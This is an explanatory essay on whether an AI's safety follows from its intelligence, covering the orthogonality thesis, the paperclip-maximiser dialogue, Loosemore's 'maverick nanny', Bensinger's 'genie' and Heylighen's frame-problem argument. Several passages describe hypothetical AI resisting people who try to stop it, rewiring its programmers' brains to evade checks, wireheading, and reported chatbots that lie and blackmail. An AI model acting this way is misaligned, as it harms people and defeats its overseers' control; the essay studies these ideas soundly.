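# Are "safe" and "capable" the same property? The dispute over what counts as intelligence in debates about AI risk

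## The question and the words it turns on

People who debate the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about how a machine's safety relates to its intelligence. Some hold that a truly intelligent machine would understand right and wrong, or at least see what people want from it, and so would not cause a catastrophe. Others hold that a machine can be extremely good at achieving its goals whatever they are, so its intelligence is no reason to think it safe. The two camps may mean different things by "intelligent", which makes it hard to tell how much of their disagreement is about machines rather than about the word.

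In 2012, a commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI risk, posted a short dialogue that contains most of the disagreement. It appeared in a thread called *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*. The first speaker says that a smart AI will surely be able to tell right from wrong, since humans can. The second asks him to forget the word "intelligence" and imagine a machine that considers every action open to it and mechanically picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. With enough computing power and knowledge of the world, it might turn the planet into a paperclip factory and resist anyone who tried to stop it, because its goal doesn't include people. The first speaker objects that such a machine "would not be truly intelligent". The second asks why the definition matters if humanity could some day build the machine anyway. The first then concedes that the machine,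 though not intelligent, is super-efficient and so can be very dangerous. The second says that this is what he meant by "superintelligent" all along.

The dialogue is one-sided. Its writer labels the first speaker "Victim" and has him concede almost at once. But the two speakers agree only about a machine that one of them has described, and neither has shown that anyone could build it. Some of the replies addressed that omission. A user called Dmytry argued that a practical machine would have its goal written somewhere in its own memory, and that it could satisfy such a goal by tampering with the memory or feeding its sensors false input (called "wireheading" in the thread) just as well as by covering the earth in factories. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, answered that a simple enough design avoids the problem, because a program that reasons about a formal description of the world,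 outputs one action and then halts has nothing to gain from a later change to its memory. They did not settle the question, and Slepnev eventually left the discussion, but they were arguing about how a machine would behave and hardly needed the word "intelligent" to do so.

### Each side says that the other misunderstands intelligence

The first speaker thinks that asking how intelligent a system is, and then separately whether it is safe, is like asking how good a surgeon is, and then separately whether the patients live. He argues that a machine that buries the planet in paperclips is not very intelligent, because it has missed something any sensible adult would see. The second speaker thinks this confuses approval with description. In his view, people refuse to call the machine intelligent because they dislike what it does, and then find their own refusal reassuring.

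His reply has a modern form in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose that an AI did world-class science thousands of times faster than the best human scientists. On some definitions it might not be truly intelligent, but its effect on the world would be enormous whatever we called it. The page compares this to a person caught in a forest fire, who burns whether or not he understands the chemistry. This seems right, but it shows only that the label makes no difference to the size of the effect, not that the effect would be a disaster. On that question, the book has separate arguments about what such machines would pursue.

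Critics of that camp accuse it of confusion in turn. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges *Superintelligence*, the book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case for catastrophic risk from AI. The post's main complaint is that Bostrom says little about what intelligence is and uses three quite different conceptions of it.

A more radical response is to give up on the word. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that "intelligence" has no stable definition in any of the fields that study it, and that tests which claim to measure it predict rather little. In their comparison, a model with a higher score on ARC, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, was not necessarily the model that people preferred on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences. They would measure generality instead, which they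 define as a model's expected performance over a whole environment of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the score of model $M$ on task $t$, between 0 and 1, and $Q$ is a probability distribution that sets how much each task counts. The proposal avoids a troublesome word, but the same dispute arises over how to choose $Q$. A model could score close to 1 whatever its aims if $Q$ contains only tasks like coding and summarizing. Adding tasks like refusing to help a poisoner makes some good behavior part of the score by definition.

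People also deny that machines are intelligent for reasons unrelated to the machines' values. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that some people accept that language models pass the Turing test (roughly, that they can pass for human in conversation) but still deny that the models are intelligent. They rely on the Chinese Room argument, according to which a system could handle symbols correctly without understanding any of them. Someone could accept this claim about what goes on inside the machine and fear the machine just as much. The first speaker in the dialogue instead denies that the machine is intelligent because of what it is trying to do.

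### A burglar and a nurse

A skilled burglar watches a street for a week, learns which alarm a house has and picks the one evening when the neighbors are out. He has *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding and carrying out effective means to goals, whatever the goals are. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use the word similarly. They drew on some seventy other definitions to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

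*Value-laden intelligence* includes that skill and adds good judgment about which goals are worth pursuing. The burglar does badly by this standard, because he has spent twenty years using his intelligence to steal televisions. Bostrom recognizes that some philosophers want this richer notion, but he reserves the word "rationality" for it. He illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man plans sensibly for his whole future except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would therefore choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent, because his planning could be flawless.

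The burglar wants the jewels for the money, and the money for his daughter's operation. He wants her to be well for no further reason. Her health is a *final goal*, something an agent pursues for its own sake.

*Capability* is what a system can do if it tries, and *propensity* is what it tends to do when it has the choice. The burglar could open his sister's safe in four minutes, but he has never touched it, although he has had her house keys for years. An examiner could measure his skill by timing him as he opened a safe, but would have to leave him alone in the house to test his restraint, preferably without letting him know that anyone was watching.

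*Alignment* is the match between what a system aims at and what its developers or users intend. *Safety* is a low risk of serious harm. An aligned system can still be unsafe, just as a nurse who shares the hospital's and her patients' wish that they recover can misread a decimal point and give ten times the right dose. An aligned system can also be bad, since an apprentice who wants exactly what a burglar wants is perfectly aligned with the burglar but harms the householders. Safety arguably depends on the nurse's circumstances too, because she is a danger to her patients when she works alone at night but poses little risk on a ward where a pharmacist checks every dose. People disagree in the same way about whether safety is a property of an AI model or of its use.

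The difference between the nurse and the burglar may also explain why intelligent people disagree. Somebody who thinks of AI systems as clumsy nurses will expect better systems to be safer, but somebody who thinks of them as possible burglars will not, because more skill would make a burglar more dangerous.

### Three claims that share one sentence

"Safe and capable are the same property" can express at least three different claims, and evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

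The claim that "safe" and "capable" are the same property could mean that the two words have the same meaning, as "bachelor" and "unmarried man" do. This is false if someone can describe a capable but dangerous machine without contradiction, whether or not such a machine could exist. The paperclip machine seems to fit that description if "capable" refers to instrumental intelligence. Someone who uses the value-laden sense will answer that "truly intelligent but murderous" is a contradiction, and in that sense may well be right. So the test can't settle the question until both sides say which sense they are using.

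The claim could also mean that neither property can exist without the other. "Equal-sided" and "equal-angled" have different meanings, yet any triangle on a flat surface that is one is also the other. Refuting a claim like this takes a possible case, and a description that sounds fine may not supply one. "The largest prime number" sounds fine, for example, but there is no such number. Safety does not require capability, since a garden rake is fairly safe and can do almost nothing. The dispute is over whether enough capability guarantees safety. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis denies that it does. It holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, though Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent machine a goal of one's choosing might still be hard in practice. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues that superintelligent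 agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible in this universe, not just logically possible.

The weakest claim is that safety and capability usually rise together. One brilliant, murderous machine would not refute it, just as one short, heavy man does not refute the tendency of taller people to weigh more. Refuting it would take a measurement across many systems that found no such tendency or found the opposite one. Arguments about what is possible help very little here. Wei Dai pointed out in the 2012 thread that different ways of building AI put different constraints on the motives the AI can have, and that nobody yet knew which ways would work. A faithful software copy of a human brain, for instance, would start out with human motives. So every combination of goals and intelligence could be possible, even if the systems people actually build have only a narrow range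 of those combinations.

People easily confuse these claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes some of this confusion to the name "orthogonality", because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" and come away with a much stronger claim than "such a machine could exist". The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who has watched several generations of AI models become both more useful and better behaved may conclude that the two must always go together, but no number of well-behaved models could establish that.

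### Defining something into existence

Suppose an engineer defines a "true bridge" as one that never falls down. By that definition, no true bridge has ever collapsed or ever will. But the definition gives a driver no reason to take a truck across a particular bridge, because the driver doesn't know whether that bridge is a true one.

The same thing happens with "true intelligence", and a little probability makes it plain. Take some powerful machine that a company is about to switch on. Let $H$ be the event that it causes a catastrophe, and let $I$ be the event that it is truly intelligent in the value-laden sense. Then

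$$P(H) = P(I)\,P(H \mid I) + P(\text{not } I)\,P(H \mid \text{not } I)$$

If we define $I$ so that a truly intelligent machine never causes a catastrophe, $P(H \mid I)$ is zero and the first term vanishes. All of the risk is then in the second term, and the definition gives no information about how large that term is. The left-hand side is unchanged, because the definition has no influence on what anyone will build.

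The value-laden sense of "intelligence" is still legitimate. People may define words as they like if they say they are doing so (philosophers call this a stipulative definition), and a demanding definition can give engineers a good target. Someone might also believe that no machine could become very powerful without acquiring good judgment about its goals. That would be a reason for optimism, but it is a factual claim about which machines are possible, and it needs its own evidence or argument.

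A definition cannot produce a dangerous machine either. In a reply to the dialogue, Paul Crowley proposed replacing "AI" with "a really powerful optimization process". The phrase removes the associations with human beings but suggests a machine pursuing one fixed outcome in the outside world. Dmytry objected that real designs might never work that way. Another user, TheAncientGeek, added that for the argument for danger to hold, it must be reasonably likely that researchers would create a paperclip machine by accident, not merely possible for such a machine to exist. The second speaker's remark that humanity could some day build such a machine therefore needs more support than any other line in the dialogue, and he offers none.

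### Four positions

Four views of how safety and capability are related have serious arguments behind them, though they do not all answer the same question. The first is that a dangerous machine is not truly intelligent, because intelligence includes good judgment about what to aim at. The opposing view is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a machine could be superb at planning and have almost any final goal. A third, more practical view is that safety is part of making AI work, because a system that does things its users never wanted works badly, and largely the same effort fixes both faults. The fourth is that safety depends on how people use a system and on what surrounds it, including who checks its work, so examining the model alone cannot show whether it is safe.

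## The view that a dangerous machine is not truly intelligent

People who hold this view usually have some reason to expect that a machine able to overpower humanity would also have common sense or good judgment, so few of them think they are only defining a word. Their reasons differ, and refuting one does not necessarily refute the others. Somebody might think, for instance, that a superintelligent machine would understand every request perfectly but doubt that it would be wise.

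### Misreading a simple request

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, imagines that people ask a superintelligent climate control system to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. The system decides that the way to do this is to get rid of all humans. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell finds this machine implausible in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019). Mitchell, who later argued in the 2023 Munk debate that AI is not an existential threat, points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a machine to surpass the best human brains in "general wisdom and social skills" as well as in science. Russell's machine would then have more of both than any human, yet fail to understand that people who want a cooler planet also want to survive.

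Mitchell thinks that nobody will ever build such a combination, because human intelligence is a single integrated system whose parts can't easily be separated. Emotions and biases that look like defects may be part of what makes people generally intelligent. She borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested in 1979 that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. A person's neurons do very fast calculations, but nobody can use that speed to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking program might have no better access to its own circuits. So a mind with a human's flexibility may not have a calculator's speed. She expects a machine's objectives to develop along with the rest of its mind as it lives among people, under the influence of the "common sense, values and social judgment without which general intelligence cannot exist". She says that she can't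 prove this.

She returned to the subject in 2022 in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, writing that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of an intelligence that has no goals of its own until someone inserts them. That may be true, but psychologists and neuroscientists study minds that evolved, and mostly ones that grew up among others. A zoologist in 1850 would have found that every animal capable of powered flight flapped its wings, but would have been wrong to conclude that nothing could fly without flapping. A social upbringing is also a weak guarantee of good behavior, since many people who had one commit crimes.

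Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the kind of machine Mitchell finds implausible is a contradiction. The nanny of the title is a machine that people have told to make them as happy as possible, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In the version Loosemore examines, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which Yudkowsky co-founded), the machine rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this. He can't see how a machine could be clever enough to be unstoppable and also believe that benevolence might mean doing this to people by force. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard made the same complaint in 2006 about Yudkowsky's example of a machine that learns to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with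 tiny smileys. Hibbard objected that the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a human face.

Loosemore then describes what the nanny would have to be like for the story to make sense. Its programmers tell it that the drip is a mistake and that a design error led it to a conclusion they never intended. The machine knows that such errors happen. It also knows that its abstract concepts are imprecise, that new information often overturns old conclusions, and that it has had to cut searches short for lack of time. Loosemore argues that a reasoner that knows all this about itself ought to take the complaint seriously, so the story works only if the machine answers "I don't care".

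Loosemore calls the assumption behind that answer the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that followed the doctrine would treat its conclusions as final, even when people showed it evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. Loosemore thinks no coherent mind could do this while knowing it was fallible. He predicts that a machine built on the doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many soft considerations at once, as human brains do. He insists that his argument requires the machine only to be consistent, not to share human morals. He also accuses Legg and Hutter of trying to "legislate away" the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" so that they can apply the word to a machine he considers logically incoherent.

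Steven Pinker gave a shorter version of this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He ridicules the idea that an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains would be dim enough to wreak havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means in context and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so engineers could not build an intelligent machine and forget to add these abilities.

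In the same discussion, Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and says that the goals are separate from it, so his argument here does not rely on a value-laden definition. He claims that understanding people is one of the skills that make up instrumental intelligence, so a machine with enough of it would understand them. This seems right, because a machine that could outwit every government on earth would have to predict people extremely well, and it could hardly do that without knowing what they meant when they talked.

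### Knowing what people meant, and caring

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, accepts that the machine would understand human wishes. His 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* answers an earlier statement of Loosemore's argument. It describes a genie that grants a wish and leaves the wisher in a heap of ashes. Bensinger says the genie may have understood the wish perfectly well and not cared what the wisher really wanted, a possibility people overlook when they assume it was stupid or malicious. Understanding human wishes is not enough to make a machine want to fulfil them.

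A good tax lawyer is in much the same position. She knows exactly what the legislature intended when it wrote an exemption for family farms, probably better than most of the legislators did, and she uses that knowledge to get the exemption for a client who owns a golf course. Nobody thinks she has misread the statute, and it would be strange to call her unintelligent.

Bensinger also argues that programmers must give the machine its goal early, when it is still too simple to understand what people value, and that they can't fully specify those values themselves. The machine may later understand that they got the goal wrong, but it will use the goal it already has to decide what to do about that. Telling the machine to "do what I mean" doesn't avoid the problem, because programmers must also turn that instruction into code before the machine can understand it. Bensinger grants that code making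 a machine truly care about its programmers' intentions would solve the problem, but he thinks finding it would take hard research, and that researchers can't count on the machine's later intelligence to do it for them.

This also answers much of the charge of infallibility. The nanny can admit that it makes mistakes and agree with its programmers that they never wanted the drip. The programmers have shown that they failed to give it the goal they intended, but not that the drip will fail to produce happiness as the nanny measures it. People react similarly to their own origins. A woman who learns that sexual desire evolved because it led to children usually keeps using contraceptives, and she doesn't have to claim to be infallible to do so.

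Loosemore's best answer is that engineers could add "checking code", which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a very good idea, but objected that a machine whose aim was to satisfy its programmers might find it easier to rewire their brains than to improve its code. In a longer version of the paper on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Loosemore replies that a machine that has to ask before it acts would have to ask about the rewiring too. It would skip the question only if it ranked efficiency above checking. Nobody has to build it that way, he says, and changing the ranking would be trivial.

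"Trivial" is probably too strong, but Loosemore is right that Yudkowsky's example depends on a particular design. However, Loosemore's answer gives up the claim he started with. Two copies of the nanny, one that puts checking first and one that puts efficiency first, could be equally good at planning and at understanding people, yet only the second would be dangerous. They differ in their priorities, so the danger no longer shows a lack of intelligence. Loosemore has instead defended the hope that engineers can build a safe machine if they take care.

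Bensinger's reply also has limits. He was thinking of a goal that programmers write by hand before the machine understands much. A language model learns what words mean from a huge amount of text, and its developers do most of their work on its behavior afterward. By then the model can interpret "do what I mean", so part of the timing problem disappears. The developers still have to get the model to act on what it understands, and Bensinger's reply doesn't establish how hard that will be. He shows that a genie might not care, which is a weaker claim than the essay's title, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care".

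### Clever and wise

Even if the machine understands everybody and still wrecks the world, a defender of this view can say that it isn't truly intelligent, because it has appalling judgment about what is worth doing. Ordinary speech gives this some support. If a man spends his savings and loses his marriage over a lawsuit about his neighbor's hedge, his friends will call him an idiot, however well he argues in court.

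Aristotle developed this idea in chapters 12 and 13 of Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness (*deinotes*), as he defines it, is the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set. It deserves praise when the goal is noble and is mere unscrupulousness when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) requires cleverness but also something more. Reasoning about what to do starts from a view of what is best to aim at, and Aristotle thinks that only a good person sees this correctly, because vice distorts the view. A bad man can therefore reason without error and still do the wrong thing, because he started from a mistaken view of what to aim at. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

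Aristotle also thinks that goodness in the full sense requires wisdom, just as wisdom requires goodness. He says that some people have good dispositions by nature but lack the understanding to guide them, and he compares them to a strong body that moves without sight and falls harder because of its strength. This is a considered theory of how thinking and character fit together, and it doesn't look like an ad hoc way to avoid calling a dangerous machine intelligent. It assumes that people can be mistaken about what is worth wanting. Some philosophers go further and expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover such mistakes through ethical reflection and change its goals, but Aristotle's distinction doesn't require that.

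The psychologist Robert Sternberg builds ethics into intelligence more directly. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), he defines adaptive intelligence as the use of collective talent for the common good. He points out that average IQ rose by about thirty points during the twentieth century, but people still heated the climate and built ever more destructive weapons. He argues that IQ tests reward narrow academic skills, which societies have mistaken for intelligence as a whole. A chemist who designs an excellent process but lets the waste run into the town's water supply would rate poorly under Sternberg's definition, however good her marks were at school. His view has much to recommend it as advice about what schools should teach and admire.

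But it gives no protection against the chemist. Sternberg's complaint is that the narrow skills work. They produce technology, which does damage when the people who control it don't care about the common good. If people without adaptive intelligence could achieve little, he would have had far less reason to write the book.

Aristotle also concedes that an unscrupulous man is fully clever, in that he can achieve his aims. The paperclip machine would have this cleverness (*deinotes*) without practical wisdom (*phronesis*), so Aristotle would refuse to call it wise. Bostrom could agree with all of this, since his argument requires only cleverness.

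A defender of this view would still have to show that bad judgment about ends also leads to bad choices of means. That sometimes happens with human beings. A tyrant who punishes people for bringing bad news soon hears only good news, and then loses a war he thought he was winning. But his vanity and temper cause this failure, and it isn't obvious that a machine that wanted paperclips would have either. The defender needs a more general reason why a mind without decent values would be bad at getting what it wants.

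### Too many things to think about

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel offers one version of the view that a dangerous machine is not truly intelligent. By "values" he means any systematic preferences, so an animal's dislike of bitter food and a person's sense of justice both count. Classical decision theory separates an agent's preferences from its knowledge of the world, and he regards the orthogonality thesis as the same separation applied to intelligent machines.

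He argues that living things never had this separation. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste is both a judgment (this is bad) and, in effect, a prediction (this may be poisonous). Eyesight works similarly, picking out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignoring the rest of the scene. Values therefore filter an animal's surroundings down to the few things worth further thought.

A mind without such filters would run into the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research. Nobody can examine every sequence of events that might turn out to matter, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Heylighen takes chess as a simple case. If a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game has about 60 turns, the number of sequences is

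$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words, with each word drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, gives

$$10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}$$

possible answers, nearly all of them gibberish. Outside games and texts there is no fixed list of moves at all. Faster computers don't help, since a computer made out of every particle in the universe would still be far too small.

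Anything that acts in the real world must therefore reject almost all of its options without examining them. To do this, it needs more than a description of the final goal. It also needs some sense, at each step, of which next steps are promising. Heylighen thinks that language models get this sense from human writing, because they learn to continue texts plausibly and the writers' values shaped those texts. His example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model will very likely complete with words like "morally wrong" and almost certainly not with "a kind of motor sport". The model learns facts and values from the same sentences and uses both to choose its next words.

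Heylighen applies this to the paperclip machine. Suppose someone asks a language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, and the model is clever enough to invent a process that could turn living tissue into paperclips. He says it would still never propose putting people into the factory. Nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step, except perhaps the many discussions of Bostrom's example. The overall goal alone does not determine the intermediate steps, because the model checks each one against a broad sense of what people find reasonable.

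A developer could try to strip all of this away and force the machine to serve a single goal. Heylighen thinks the frame problem would then return. A machine built to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to account for hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then for how the remedies affect one another. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust, and replacing metal with concrete brings concrete rot. He concludes that such a machine would almost certainly never manage to do the things that would make it dangerous.

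This is the most promising argument for the view because it does not depend on how anyone defines intelligence. If it is right, a machine with one fixed goal and no human values would be bad at pursuing that goal.

But the frame problem shows at most that an agent needs some values, and the dangerous agent could have bad ones. When Heylighen writes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", he means that preferences of some kind steer it, which is a much weaker claim than that intelligence requires good judgment. By his own account, natural selection promotes selfishness and a drive for dominance, which he blames for the coups and poisonings by which would-be Roman emperors and medieval kings got rid of their rivals. A man who poisons an emperor has bad values but an excellent sense of relevance. He knows who tastes the food and which of the guards needs money, and he ignores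 facts that don't affect his plan.

Heylighen answers that AI has a different history. Developers and users select systems for being useful, so he sees no reason for the systems to acquire an emperor's ambitions. He may be right, but this is a separate argument, and it makes the safety of AI depend on how people train it. If they trained a system by having it compete with other systems for resources, his account of evolution suggests that it would be less cooperative.

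The claim that a single goal can't guide a search also looks too strong. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess, played against itself, and learned to estimate which positions tend to lead to a win. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. AlphaZero was trained only to win, and through that training it learned which moves were worth examining. Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world, and that no machine could practice enough in the open world without borrowing from human experience. That may be true, but his argument would then depend on the openness of the world, and the enormous number for chess would add very little to it. A machine also doesn't have to anticipate or remove every obstacle to be dangerous.

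The part about language models is more convincing. A system that has learned from human writing probably picks up a great deal of ordinary decency along with its facts, which is a reason to expect fewer of the bizarre catastrophes in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's examples. It is a weaker reason to expect good behavior in general, because a model that can correctly finish a sentence about innocent people can also write a convincing speech for a villain. Heylighen thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts include plans for murder or theft, but crime novels and court reports are full of them.

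Heylighen admits elsewhere in the paper that a language model might blackmail someone. In his example, the model digs up incriminating information about a user's boss to help the user keep a job. He wants developers to train models to refuse such steps, which would hardly be necessary if the models always filtered them out as implausible. Mitchell also wrote a July 2025 column about chatbots that lie and blackmail, which she introduced in her newsletter *AI*. A filter that learns from human writing may well rule out things no one has ever done, such as turning people into paperclips, but still allow blackmail, because people have been doing it for centuries.

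## The view that intelligence and goals can vary independently

People who think that intelligence and goals can vary independently do not infer a machine's goals from how intelligent it is, because they expect machines to be like a burglar, whose skill does not show what he wants.

Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis is the standard statement of this view, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He pictures a graph on which every point represents a possible agent. One point represents a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another represents a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi forever. He thinks people misjudge such machines because the only minds they know well are human ones, which form a small cluster among all possible minds. He points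 out that even Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill, who may seem to have had nothing in common, had nearly identical brains.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the instrumental sense because he wants to predict what machines would do, whether or not a philosopher would call them rational. Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be a better word, since "intelligence" has too many connotations. He keeps the established term but treats "superintelligence" and "superefficient algorithm" as synonyms. The choice of words matters, he argues, because it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms designed by humans would accomplish the same task. The substitution is a useful check, although "algorithm" has its own connotations, suggesting a program that does one job without evaluating it. Some critics complain that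 this narrow sense of "intelligence" also begs the question, and Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that the wider argument for catastrophic risk uses it consistently.

The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone, without some desire, never move anyone to act. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about ethics and have no desire to act on them. But Bostrom tries not to rely on this view. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Its design might even be so alien that nothing inside it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom needs only one of these to be possible. Someone could accept all three possibilities and still think that a very intelligent machine would *probably* discover moral truths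 and act on them.

### Exceptions to the thesis

Armstrong admits that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and so aren't compatible with every level of it. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay efficient for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become efficient in the first place. The same applies to an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Armstrong's most technical example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Roughly, a reasoner's Gödel statement is a true sentence that that reasoner cannot prove, so each time the agent improves, the statement it wants to prove changes and is again out of reach.

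Other goals are too complicated to use. An agent could hardly act on a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that took twenty years to check each time. Bostrom mentions a similar limit for very simple systems, which may not have enough memory for complex motives.

Armstrong therefore defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of manageable complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also drops the idea that intelligence and goals "freely vary", because he finds it hard to say what that would mean for an agent that changes over time. He needs to argue only about highly intelligent agents, since it is always possible to make an agent stupider.

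These exceptions give little reason to expect that intelligence will make machines safe. The goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is short and does not involve anyone's intelligence. A full description of what people care about would be much longer, and Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values.

### Three plans and two goals

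Suppose a machine runs a town's wire factory and has generated three plans for the coming year. For each plan, it predicts how many paperclips the factory will make and how the plan will affect the townspeople's welfare, both in made-up units.

| Plan | Paperclips | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −5 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 9 |

The machine picks A if its owner tells it to maximize paperclips and C if she tells it to maximize welfare. In both cases it considers the same plans, makes the same predictions and compares the results in the same way. The only difference is which column it reads. The paperclip version predicts the harm to the people in the town exactly as well as the welfare version does, so it has not overlooked them.

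The owner could also ask for a mixture, in which the machine maximizes

$$\text{paperclips} + w \times \text{welfare}$$

where $w$ is the weight that it gives to welfare. The machine picks A if $w$ is below 4/9, B if $w$ is between 4/9 and 1, and C if $w$ is above 1. So a machine can give some weight to people's welfare and still choose the plan that harms them.

Improving the search doesn't necessarily help. With $w$ at 1/2, the machine picks B, which scores 8. Suppose a faster computer lets it find a fourth plan, D, with 30 units of paperclips and −40 of welfare. D scores 10, so the machine drops B and does far more damage, although its goal hasn't changed. The better search might equally have found a plan that was good for everybody. The machine's skill guarantees neither outcome, because the result depends on what plans there are to find.

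The example is easy to follow because it keeps the goal in a separate slot. Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true for such a machine, since its builders could replace the goal and leave the rest alone. But neural networks and human beings have no obvious slot like this, and the rest of his argument doesn't rely on one. The table also leaves out the difficulty Heylighen considers decisive, because somebody has already narrowed everything the factory could do to three options. If a machine's values help determine which plans it considers, replacing its goal might leave it with plans that are useless for the new one. Experiments that change a trained model's values and then measure its skills are better evidence on this point than a table.

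### Scoring an agent that doesn't want the reward

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned the instrumental sense of "intelligence" into a formula. In their framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one of their examples, two 50-cent coins are tossed each round and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, but an intelligent player who notices a bias will switch to another number.

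They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, defined as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The symbol $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V(\pi, \mu)$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth. The score $\Upsilon$ (the Greek letter upsilon)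 is the sum of these weighted expected rewards.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 usually say 10, although a polynomial that also fits those four numbers gives 58. This weighting is the most disputed part of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in environments with a complexity below 100 almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*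 (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

The source of the reward matters most for the dispute about goals. Legg and Hutter wanted a way to set a task for any agent, including one that doesn't understand language, so they borrowed the method of an animal trainer who hands out food. The tester decides what counts as success by choosing the environment. In one environment the agent earns reward for winning at chess, and in another for keeping a room warm. A high score means the agent is good at earning whatever reward the tester offers, but it isn't evidence of what the agent would pursue if no one offered a reward.

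The definition also assumes that the agent is pursuing the reward. Suppose a tester gives both versions of the factory machine a reward of 0.1 for every unit of paperclips. The paperclip version picks A and scores 1. The welfare version picks C and scores 0.1, even though it is just as good at prediction and search and predicts that A would score higher. If the tester rewarded welfare instead, the ranking would be reversed. Likewise, a cat that ignores a puzzle box full of treats may lack the intelligence to open it or may just not be hungry.

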